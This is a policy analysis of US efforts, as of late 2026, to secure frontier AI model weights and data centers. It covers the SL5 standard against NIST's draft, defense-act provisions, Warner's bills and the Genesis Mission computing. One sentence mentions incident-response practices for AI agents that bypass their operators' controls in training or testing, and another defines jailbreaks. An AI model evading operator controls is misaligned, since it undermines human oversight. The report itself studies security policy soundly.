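The Task Force describes a much stronger attacker than those NIST describes. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The operation could last years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to systems that the attackers' government has built up over decades.

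The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, so each control already has a NIST version. Many NIST versions leave blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often to rescreen staff or which doors need extra protection. The Task Force fills in these blanks or adds stricter instructions. The table compares four of the standard's controls with the nearest NIST text.

| SL5 control | What the Task Force requires | Nearest NIST text |
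|---|---|---|
| Facilities: stray signals, PE-19(1) | Radio shielding and separate power conditioning wherever people or machines can reach protected models | SP 800-53 refers to national policy, based on the information's security category or classification; the 2026 draft leaves buildings to another effort |
| Hardware: tampering, SR-9 | Physical protection for AI chips wherever secret data exists unencrypted, possibly including automatic erasure | SP 800-53 requires a tamper protection program; the draft recommends a root of trust and confidential computing |
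| Staff: screening, PS-3 | A disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances, interviews for the most sensitive jobs, and new checks every 13 to 18 months | SP 800-53 requires screening before access, with the organization choosing when to repeat it; the draft leaves personnel to another effort |
| Outgoing data: theft, SC-7(10) | A hardware limit slow enough to make stealing the weights infeasible | SP 800-53 requires organizations to prevent theft and run tests; the draft says some sites can limit speeds |

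The first row shows why a company can't rely on the general catalog alone. NIST's control on stray signals depends partly on how the government has classified the information. A commercial model's weights are usually unclassified, so the control might require little or nothing at a private data center. Thiergart and colleagues solve this by treating protected models as if they were classified when applying the control.

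The hardware row involves a technical disagreement about confidential computing. Guo and Tomlinson write that it keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the data center's operators. Thiergart and colleagues point out that chips must work on some data unencrypted, so the processing cores remain a target for someone with physical access. They found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor for some of this protection, and that chipmakers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Confidential computing should stop many hackers and dishonest administrators, but a foreign intelligence service that can reach the chip might get around it.

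The two documents also treat multi-site training differently. The SL5 standard requires the systems that use the weights directly to sit in an isolated "Weight Enclave" inside a single building. If another site needs more data than the speed limit allows, staff must carry it there on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make multi-site training infeasible. A company that has spent billions of dollars connecting its data centers would almost certainly fight a NIST standard with the same rule.

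NIST would also have trouble copying the staffing rules. The Task Force allows only people in its highest vetting tier to enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues think companies may need classified contracts, government help or a new law if private vetting proves inadequate. NIST can't provide any of these by publishing guidance.

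NIST's timing matters because designers have to build security features into a chip before manufacturing begins, and shielding also needs early planning. The Task Force started with buildings and hardware for the same reason. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If NIST finishes its standard only after the current wave of construction, many sites will already have permanent weaknesses.

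### Federal standards as of October 2026

Some of the strictest proposals have at least reached officials. NIST held its planned workshop online on July 22 and 23 as part of its effort to develop AI data center standards, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*. The agenda (NIST, 2026) includes Thiergart on the SL5 standard, a RAND researcher on an SL3 standard, and Tomlinson on a "Security Standard Framework". NIST published its draft four days after the workshop ended, so the discussion probably had little effect on that version.

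The comment period closed on September 25. NIST doesn't appear to have published the comments by early October, although anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act. In late August, the Guo and Tomlinson publication page listed only the July draft, and no later version seems to have come out. Wiley Rein had urged companies to ask for flexibility in how they carry out the guidance, so some companies probably asked for softer wording in their comments.

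The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were supposed to lead the work with NIST. An official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence gave opening remarks at the July workshop, and the Pentagon's supercomputing program helped organize it. Neither the Pentagon nor the intelligence agencies have publicly released a separate standard for high-security AI data centers, although Congress has told the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys. They could be working on a classified or restricted one.

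In a workshop talk, Luis Cosio presented a possible version for intelligence facilities called "AI705", an overlay that adapts the government's rules for secure rooms to frontier AI data centers. Cosio is a co-author of the SL5 standard and spoke for the Task Force, so this is another outside proposal that officials would have to adopt.

NIST did work with the NSA on a narrower problem. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, helped write them. The Foundation for American Innovation had also called for AI incident response plans, but wanted them to cover stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints too.

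Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centers lack established security standards, guidelines and best practices. ETSI, a European standards body, had started to fill this gap a few weeks earlier. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that ETSI's new specification prohibits remote access to the most powerful administrator accounts. It also requires operators to protect models when storing, moving or using them, and calls for separating customers' work on shared chips. These requirements are firmer than NIST's guidance, but they cover the computing platform rather than physical security or staff.

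## What Congress enacted and proposed

Congress can require private companies to protect their computers and can pay for the work, which a President generally can't do alone. In December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to set security rules for the AI it buys and the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign states. The best-known AI bills of 2026 focus on testing and auditing models.

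Both enacted measures are in U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on December 18, 2025. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's newsletter *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*, the act has 37 AI-related sections, and most of the AI provisions Congress has passed are in annual defense acts. Members of both parties consider these acts must-pass, so short AI provisions can become law without a separate vote.

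### Security rules for the AI the Pentagon buys

Section 1513 comes closest to binding private developers. Under the text in ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the department acquires. The Secretary must then amend the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework's best practices.

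The framework must address insider threats in the department's workforce, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems. It must prioritize the most capable systems, which sophisticated attackers are likely to want most. The strictest rules for contractors must provide "protection that is similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

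This benchmark is higher than those Biden's lease terms and NIST's draft guidance set for private companies. But it is inexact, because some national security systems are isolated and classified, while others are unclassified military networks with outside connections. A contractor could therefore provide "similar" protection with or without an air gap, depending on which systems the Secretary means.

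The definition of the technology is also broad, covering the model weights, source code and training data of any AI system the department acquires, along with "details of any methods and algorithms" used to develop it. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect these secrets even more than the weights. The rules apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts such technology under an agreement with the department, so they can cover cloud companies as well as developers.

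Suppose the Pentagon licenses a commercial model that a company trained in Texas the year before. The department could argue that it has acquired the system, including the weights in Texas. The company could reply that it trained the model for its own purposes and isn't developing anything under the contract. There is some support for each reading in the text, which also requires the Secretary to tailor the rules narrowly to the work each contractor does. A sale to the Pentagon could require better security at a frontier lab if the purchasing rules adopt the department's reading, but may protect only the copy the military uses if they adopt the company's.

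Even under the broad reading, none of the rules cover the company's next model until the department acquires it. A spy could copy the model's weights before then, during training.

The Secretary must also weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the benefit of better security. RAND's experts disagreed on how large that harm would be, and the act doesn't specify how much delay is acceptable. A Secretary who wanted mild rules could use this clause to justify them.

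To save work, the framework must draw on existing documents where possible, including NIST's Special Publication 800 series. NIST's draft on AI data centers belongs to that series, so defense contracts could make its advice compulsory for some developers. The framework must also extend the department's cybersecurity programs, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive unclassified information.

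### The Pentagon's deadlines

Section 1512 covers the department's own use of AI. It requires a cybersecurity and governance policy that addresses counterfeit parts, data poisoning, unauthorized access and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions), according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The department has 180 days to write the policy, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*, an analysis for government contractors. ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* also lists a report on threats and defenses.

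Section 1535 of the same act creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior defense officials. The committee must develop a policy on how the department should evaluate, adopt and control systems more advanced than today's, including AGI. It must also study where the technology is heading and what adversaries are doing. It can advise the Pentagon on AGI but has no authority over the companies that might build it.

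| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the steering committee | April 1, 2026 |
| Adopt the department-wide security policy | June 16, 2026 |
| Update Congress on the framework for purchased AI | June 16, 2026 |
| Report on threats and defenses | August 31, 2026 |
| Deliver the steering committee's findings | January 31, 2027 |
| Finish the framework and change the purchasing rules | None |

The last row matters most to contractors. The Secretary could meet the June deadline by sending the congressional defense committees an update saying that work on the framework was continuing, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it. Companies have no new duties under section 1513 until the department changes its purchasing rules or otherwise puts the requirements into contracts.

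### The AI security playbook

Another part of the defense act began as a more ambitious proposal. On June 11, 2025, Republicans Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar and Democrats Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in the House. It would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI technologies from theft by states and other well-resourced attackers. MeriTalk reported that Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, called AI "a strategic asset" rather than "just another tech trend".

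Much of the playbook would have been advice for private developers. The NSA would have looked for weaknesses in their data centers and identified which models, components and research insights would most help someone who stole them. It would also have had to identify which levels of security, "if any", would need substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing advanced AI.

For those levels, the NSA would have had to describe "a hypothetical initiative" to build AI "in a highly secure governmental environment". The description would have had to cover the protection of model weights, staff vetting and security clearances, access control, counterintelligence and emergency plans. This is the closest any of these bills comes to Aschenbrenner's project or Nevo's government-owned sites. However, the bill would have required only a study, and under its terms the part on security levels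 did not authorize or require any regulation.

The study could still have been useful, because the NSA knows much more than outsiders about what foreign intelligence services can do. It could have told Congress whether Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert was right to doubt that private labs could keep their model weights from China, and what a government site would need that a company couldn't provide.

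The bill also contains unusually good evidence of outside influence. It would have required the NSA to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to secure AI models from nation-states. The clause doesn't name RAND, but RAND runs several such centers and had published the best-known report on that subject a year earlier. The bill's sponsors almost certainly knew of RAND's work. But RAND's report had not proposed a government initiative, so the clause doesn't show where the sponsors got that idea.

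Congress next considered the playbook as section 411 of the House's intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2026. This version kept the study and gave the NSA more time. In November 2025, Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced their own version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). Its text calls for "guidance" and leaves out the study, though FedScoop described it as a playbook bill too.

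The House and Senate intelligence committees then negotiated a joint text, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. Congress included that text in the defense act, where the playbook became section 6601. ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) gives the final wording, which is much closer to the Senate's version than to the House's.

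| Question | House bill | House intelligence bill | Senate bill | Enacted section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the NSA write? | A playbook | A playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
| Must it study building AI in a secure government environment? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Does the text mention staff vetting? | Yes, in the study | Yes, in the study | Yes, as a defense against insiders | No |
| Does it cover sabotage? | No, only theft | No, only theft | Yes | Yes |
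| When is the final report to Congress due? | 270 days | One year | One year | No report required |

The enacted version names nation-states as the attackers and covers the whole life of an AI product, including development. The NSA must identify weaknesses, work out what would help an adversary most, and suggest ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. It may cooperate with companies that volunteer and provide computing resources for joint work on model security, but companies don't have to follow its advice.

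The NSA must publish the guidance, but it has no deadline. It can also choose the recipients and classify the contents, so an AI company could receive the guidance without the public seeing it. The joint guidance on AI data that the NSA released in May 2025 came seven months before the law, so it can't be a response to it. Section 6601 doesn't require any agency to produce anything called a playbook, and the study of a secure government environment is no longer required.

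### The main proposals of 2026

The table lists the main AI bills relevant to the security of frontier models. The first two are part of a package that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, released on July 21, 2026.

| Proposal | Main duty | Who must comply | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act, S.5061 | Give the NSA access to a model 21 days before release | Providers of frontier models | At least $100,000 a day | Introduced in July 2026 |
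| Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, S.5054 | Report water, electricity and backup power | Data centers of 25 megawatts or more | Up to $50,000 a day for negligence, $100,000 for knowing failures | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Undergo independent audits and report hazards | Frontier developers | $1 million per violation | Draft; a bill covering one part introduced in July 2026 |
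| Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, S.4615 | Share threat information and offer a test site | The NSA | None for companies, which can choose to take part | Reported by the Senate committee in May 2026 |

### Testing under Warner's Secure AI Act

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or could if modified, at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST would develop tests to determine which models qualify. Its members would include government officials and outside experts, some from AI companies.

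At least 21 days before release, the provider would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA would test the model and send the provider security advice, but the provider could then release the model without following that advice. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The firm notes that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days or if the provider disputes the results.

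The Attorney General would have to give a provider seven days' notice before starting enforcement. To avoid the penalty, the provider would have to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. The bill sets no maximum fine, but at the minimum rate a provider would pay $36.5 million over a full year, less than half the reported cost of training GPT-4.

In *Data Centers, AI, and What Comes Next*, Warner compares the tests to crash tests for new cars and asks "why in the world" the country would release the most powerful models without similar checks. The comparison works for the danger a model poses to its users and to other people's computers, but not for the danger that someone steals the model before the test, since a car company loses little if a thief takes one prototype.

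The handover could create a new security problem. The NSA would hold, or at least have access to, the weights of every major American model shortly before release, which would make its test site a very attractive target. The bill would also let operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure, along with their software suppliers, use the site to check how a new model might affect their systems. RAND's warning about less secure copies applies here, and the NSA has lost some of its own hacking tools.

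This objection is weaker for most models, because three weeks later the company will load the same weights onto many machines that answer requests from the internet. Those machines are probably easier to attack than a test site run by the NSA, and the bill also requires a secure environment for the tests. The risk is greater for a model that its developer would otherwise keep on an isolated network, but the duty to submit a model applies only to those that enter commerce. A company that used its best model only internally, to automate its own research, probably wouldn't have to submit it.

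This gap matters because the SL5 Task Force was most concerned about companies that use AI to do their own research. Such a company might have an extremely valuable model for months before releasing anything. S.5061 would impose no test or security requirement on it during that time.

### What the Secure AI Act offers the labs

Section 7 of the bill, titled "Security of artificial intelligence systems and laboratories", would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead work on best practices for supply chain risks in training and maintaining models. These risks include attempts by foreign adversaries to steal a model's abilities or sabotage the computers used for training. Despite its title, the section sets no security requirements for laboratories.

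The NSA would also run a pilot program of at least three years to share intelligence with AI companies and data center operators that serve federal agencies. Companies could use the intelligence only to protect the supply chains of models that the government buys. The program could not set standards or best practices for AI development.

The NIST board would separately recommend cybersecurity measures for developers and ways to assess the risks from their employees. Board members would need Top Secret clearances unless officials denied or restricted them, but the bill doesn't require clearances for the engineers who can copy a model's weights.

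Warner could argue that the mandatory parts would still improve on the current system. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI relies on companies to volunteer their models. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A law would at least give every company the same basic duty. But it would leave the NIST board to develop the tests, so companies wouldn't know at first which models the law covered.

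*Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), a page in the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, listed no co-sponsors for the bill in August. King & Spalding thought that Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended, but that Congress might return to some of the issues in 2027.

### Data center disclosure and the tax lever

Warner's data center bill covers water, electricity and taxes. According to *A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), it aims to give communities accurate information about the facilities built near them. It would also deny AI data centers bonus depreciation unless they earned a high green building rating. This tax break lets a company deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately instead of over many years.

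Some of the information would interest a saboteur too. King & Spalding's list of required disclosures includes backup power capacity, the fuel stored on site and how far buildings must stand from the property line. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency would publish the reports online every year. The special forces operators who spoke to the Harrises wanted to find cheap ways of disabling a data center, and it would help them to know how long the backup generators can run. Some of this is already visible from the air or in local permits, so Congress could probably keep the water and electricity figures public and restrict the rest.

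Congress could use the same kind of tax condition to pay for security without building anything. Developers could earn a larger deduction for meeting a security standard, as they can for a green rating. This would resemble the Institute for Progress's bargain of federal help in return for security commitments, and unlike a lease term, it would apply on private land. NIST would first have to finish a standard that inspectors could check. Another bill in Warner's package would remove the same tax break from AI data centers for five years to pay for worker retraining, so Congress would have to choose between the two uses.

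### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a long draft of a broader bill, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). It would require frontier developers to undergo audits by independent organizations licensed by CAISI. The auditors would look for critical safety incidents, and developers would have to report any potential hazard the auditors found.

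NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits and data-sharing requirements could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. An auditor with access to several labs would also be a useful target for a foreign spy service. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, an advocacy group, replied that going without the auditors would be riskier.

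Steinhauser's answer is stronger if the auditors inspect the training site as well as the model. A company has reasons to overlook a weakness that would be expensive to fix, while an outsider may report it. CAISI could also require auditing firms to protect what they learn as a condition of their licenses. If the audits examined only how a finished model behaves, the company would share sensitive information without getting much help against theft.

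Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on audits and transparency reports in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The stated purpose of Congress' *The Frontier Act* is federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier AI. It is therefore potentially broader than Warner's pre-release test, which starts only when a company is ready to sell.

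### The fiscal 2027 defense and intelligence bills

Two months before Warner released his package, the Senate Intelligence Committee took a more cautious approach in U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The act contains a similar program for sharing threat information and a similar NSA test site, but companies would submit their models voluntarily, whereas Warner's bill would require them to do so.

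The earlier text also requires any participant that receives threat information to be a "United States citizen" that develops or operates AI models or the infrastructure they need. Read literally, this could exclude the companies the program is for, since a corporation isn't ordinarily a citizen in that sense. Warner's bill uses "United States person", a broader legal term that normally includes companies.

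Another provision of the intelligence bill would require intelligence agencies to report on the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses a transfer of American model weights or advanced chips abroad. The report would help officials judge a sale to a foreign buyer, but the requirement wouldn't cover theft, which involves no license.

U.S. Congress' *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark* is the House's starting text for the annual defense bill, the draft that a committee amends before sending the bill to the full chamber. Most AI legislation is included in defense acts, so the threat-sharing program, or parts of Warner's proposal, could have a better chance of passing in this bill than alone. But negotiators could weaken them, as they did with the playbook.

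### Whether Congress has paid for a secure training site

None of these measures pays for a secured facility where a company could train a frontier model. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to identify funding for its framework, and section 6601 provides no specific sum for the NSA's guidance. Warner's bill would subsidize some users of the NSA's test site without setting an amount, and the site would be for testing finished models rather than training new ones.

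The defense act did authorize money for cyber agencies, including about $73 million for Cyber Command, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). Nevo had estimated that full-scale secure sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Congress must appropriate the authorized money separately.

Intelligence budgets are harder to check. The administration asked for $81.9 billion for national intelligence programs in fiscal 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Most of the details are secret, and some of that money could go to secure computing. A gigawatt training site would be difficult to hide, though, because it would need as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

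| Question | Section 1513 (enacted) | Section 6601 (enacted) | S.5061 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover frontier training? | Possibly, for models the Pentagon acquires | Yes, through guidance | Only through best practices and shared intelligence |
| Which attacker must be withstood? | Highly capable cyber attackers | Nation-states, with no level of capability | Foreign adversaries, with no level of capability |
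| Is isolation required? | Not stated; the strictest rules must resemble those for national security systems | No | No |
| Are staff vetted? | The framework covers insider threats but specifies no vetting | No requirement | Recommendations for labs; clearances for board members |
| What does the state fund, host or run? | No training site | Guidance, and possibly computing for joint research | A test site for finished models |
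| Is anyone bound, with money and a date? | Contractors, after the rules change; no final deadline or set sum | The NSA, with no deadline or set sum | Providers, 21 days before release; no set sum |

Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Sections 1513 and 6601 remain in force, so the Pentagon and the NSA could use them to ask for much stronger security without another vote.

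## The computing the government built and bought

Congress has not paid for a secure site where companies could train frontier models, but federal agencies are getting AI computing in two ways. The Energy Department is adding AI supercomputers at its national laboratories, mostly for open scientific research. The military and intelligence agencies rent classified cloud computing and run commercial models on it.

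### The Genesis Mission order

The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which Trump signed on November 24 as Executive Order 14363, calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A White House press release from the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names the Apollo program as the inspiration instead. Apollo is the closer match because it was a public program and the Genesis Mission gives hundreds of institutions access to its tools.

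A year earlier, the US-China Commission had used the Manhattan Project comparison for a race to AGI. Trump's order aims to apply AI to scientific problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and doesn't mention AGI.

The order directs the Energy Secretary to set up the American Science and Security Platform, which would connect the laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models and automated experiments. A team looking for a stronger alloy, for example, could train a model on decades of laboratory results and have an AI agent propose new mixtures. A robotic laboratory could then make and test the most promising ones, and the team could use the measurements to improve the model.

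The order requires the platform to support "large-scale model training", but the models it describes are "domain-specific foundation models", each built for a field of science. A model that predicts how alloys behave can be much smaller than a frontier model, which has to handle almost any subject.

Section 3(b) requires the Secretary to run the platform in line with "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards". This mostly restates rules the department already had to follow. The section doesn't specify which attackers the platform must withstand or require isolation, though the classification rules would require isolation for secret work.

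The order is stricter about people, requiring the Secretary to establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of anyone who wants to use the platform. None of the earlier presidential documents used such strong language about vetting, but the order doesn't define those standards. The clause also covers only the platform's users and collaborators, so it doesn't require an AI company that supplies a model to vet the employees who trained it.

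### The first year's progress and money

The order's deadlines ran from the day Trump signed it. The Secretary had until January 23, 2026, to list at least 20 scientific challenges and until February 22 to identify the available computing. By August 21 he had to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge, if Congress had provided the money.

The department published 26 challenges in February and later expanded the list to 33. In July it showed the platform at a summit in Washington, as FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience and isn't good evidence that researchers were already using the platform.

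The Model Access Gateway, one of the features in the video, lets a researcher choose a frontier model and start using it without a separate purchase. The government's main program for AI in science therefore gets its most capable general models from outside suppliers. Researchers from laboratories, universities and companies can reach the platform through a single login. This is convenient for science, but it makes the platform very different from the isolated networks that Aschenbrenner and Nevo wanted.

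The department had also chosen 278 research teams from 342 institutions by July. In October it added 18 projects, bringing the first-year total to 297 by its own count (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) put the larger "phase II" awards in that round at $159 million. The largest project from July is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and more cheaply.

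Other federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Mission. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Defense Department expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, partly in computing time and access to models.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's $1.2 billion budget request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The Senate's draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in fiscal 2027. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Mission, told FedScoop that "we're limited" by funding.

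This budget is too small to justify the comparison to the Manhattan Project. Even if the other agencies spent their $5 billion in one year, that spending as a share of national output would be about a twentieth of the Manhattan Project's in its peak year.

### The laboratories' AI supercomputers

In October 2025, a month before the order, the Energy Department and its laboratories announced several AI supercomputers, most of which they later linked to the Genesis Mission. The laboratories host the machines, and chip companies share the cost of some.

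| Machine | Laboratory | Size | Status in late 2026 | Classified or open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | More than 4,000 AMD chips | Opened to users in November 2026 | Open science |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | No chip count announced | Delivery due in 2028 | Open science |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | Due in 2026; still in planning at midyear | Open science |
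| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | No delivery date announced | Open science |
| Mission | Los Alamos, New Mexico | No chip count announced | Full deployment due in 2027 or 2028 | Classified |
| Vision | Los Alamos | No chip count announced | Full deployment due in 2027 or 2028 | Unclassified |

Lux and Discovery come from a $1 billion deal between the department and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Oak Ridge operates Lux, but only about half of its computing time goes to the Genesis Mission. The other half goes to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) describes AMD's half as "up for sale". Commercial customers may therefore share a federal machine with government projects, and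 Oak Ridge has to keep their work separate.

Solstice would be by far the largest. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) says researchers will use Solstice and Equinox to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". This is the clearest official statement that anyone will train frontier models on a government site. The announcement doesn't mention protecting those models, and it says both machines will be "seamlessly connected" to the department's scientific instruments and data. If the researchers publish the weights, as open science projects often do, the weights won't need protection from theft.

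E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* noted that the announcement gave no price or delivery date for Solstice. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would be located. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* later confirmed that Solstice and Equinox would both be on its campus, but in mid-2026 it still described them as "in the planning stages", although Equinox had been due in the first half of that year. Equinox had probably not opened by November, since TechRadar called Lux the first Genesis supercomputer to go live.

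In July 2026, Argonne asked companies how they might build, run and pay for a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its campus. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that the center would have computing at the scale of 100,000 chips, with Nvidia as the main supplier. This closely matches Solstice, the department's largest AI supercomputer, which was announced nine months earlier. The center is probably the same project or its replacement, although neither Smith nor Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) mentions Solstice. Argonne was still looking for investors, and estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money within 18 months.

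Mission is the new machine most likely to have classified-grade isolation. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) plans to run it "exclusively in the classified space", where it will replace an older supercomputer used for national security simulations. Vision will have similar AI abilities but will be used for unclassified research. Los Alamos expected both to be operating in 2027, while NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Both projects depend on continued funding from Congress.

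### Whether a government machine could train a frontier model

The amount of computing in a training run is roughly the machine's top speed, multiplied by the share of that speed it achieves and by the length of the run. Lux can do up to 20 × 10^18 calculations per second in a number format that developers use for training. Well-run training often achieves about 40 percent of top speed.

The Genesis Mission's half of Lux comes to 1.75 million node-hours a year (a node is one server in the machine). Spread over about 500 nodes, this would keep the whole machine busy for 146 days, or 12.6 million seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives:

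20 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 12.6 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 calculations

That equals the reporting threshold President Biden set in 2023, which was just above the computing used to train the largest models of the time. If all the Genesis teams gave up their time on Lux for a year, the government could train one model with about that much computing. Companies have since trained models with several times as much, so Lux can't realistically produce a frontier model.

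Solstice would have about 25 times as many chips as Lux, each roughly as fast as one of Lux's, so it could do 146 days of Lux's work in about six days. A machine like that could plausibly have trained a frontier model in 2026, but Solstice didn't exist yet.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a useful comparison for Solstice because both use the same generation of Nvidia chips. Abilene's developer, Crusoe, designed the campus to draw 1.2 gigawatts and aimed to finish it in 2026. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle planned to buy about 400,000 chips for it, four times as many as Solstice would have and about 100 times as many as Lux. 3DTested's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt* puts Solstice at 200 megawatts, a sixth of Abilene's power, but the Energy Department's announcement doesn't confirm that figure.

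The government already owns one large classified machine that could do some of this work. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 44,000 older AMD chips. At AMD's published speeds, it could perform 10^26 calculations in about five weeks. But the National Nuclear Security Administration built it to simulate nuclear weapons, and every week of AI training would take a week away from those simulations.

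Besides chips, a national laboratory would need training methods and engineers to build a frontier model, and most of those are at private companies. The laboratory would have to hire people away from the companies, at federal salaries, or bring the companies in as partners.

### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

Agencies avoid the expense of training by buying access to a finished model. The details vary, but the process usually goes like this:

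1. A company trains the model in its own or a rented data center, with whatever security it has chosen.
2. A cloud company or an agency prepares computers inside a classified network. An official accredits the system.
3. Staff check the model files and move them into the network, on a physical drive or through a controlled one-way transfer.
4. Operators with security clearances load the weights onto chips there.
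5. Cleared users send the model questions and documents. Their questions and the model's answers stay inside the network.
6. When the company releases a better model, the staff repeat the transfer and the checks.

Microsoft completed an early version of this in May 2024, when it put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a top-secret cloud with no internet connection. It told Bloomberg the work had taken about 18 months. The model could read classified files but couldn't learn from them, so one user's secrets wouldn't end up in its weights. By then GPT-4 had been available to the public for over a year, which shows how far classified users can fall behind.

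In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer, for researchers there and at two other nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

Like the Action Plan's data centers, this protects the agency's secrets and its copy of the weights, but not the developer's training site. The developer also can't watch for misuse on a network that most of its staff aren't allowed to see.

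### Cloud and model contracts

Agencies were renting classified computing long before they needed it for large AI models. In 2020, the CIA chose Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM to supply cloud services to the intelligence agencies. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose all of these companies except IBM for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work and has a ceiling of $9 billion. These contracts let agencies order AI computing along with storage and ordinary software, so their ceilings don't show how much goes to AI.

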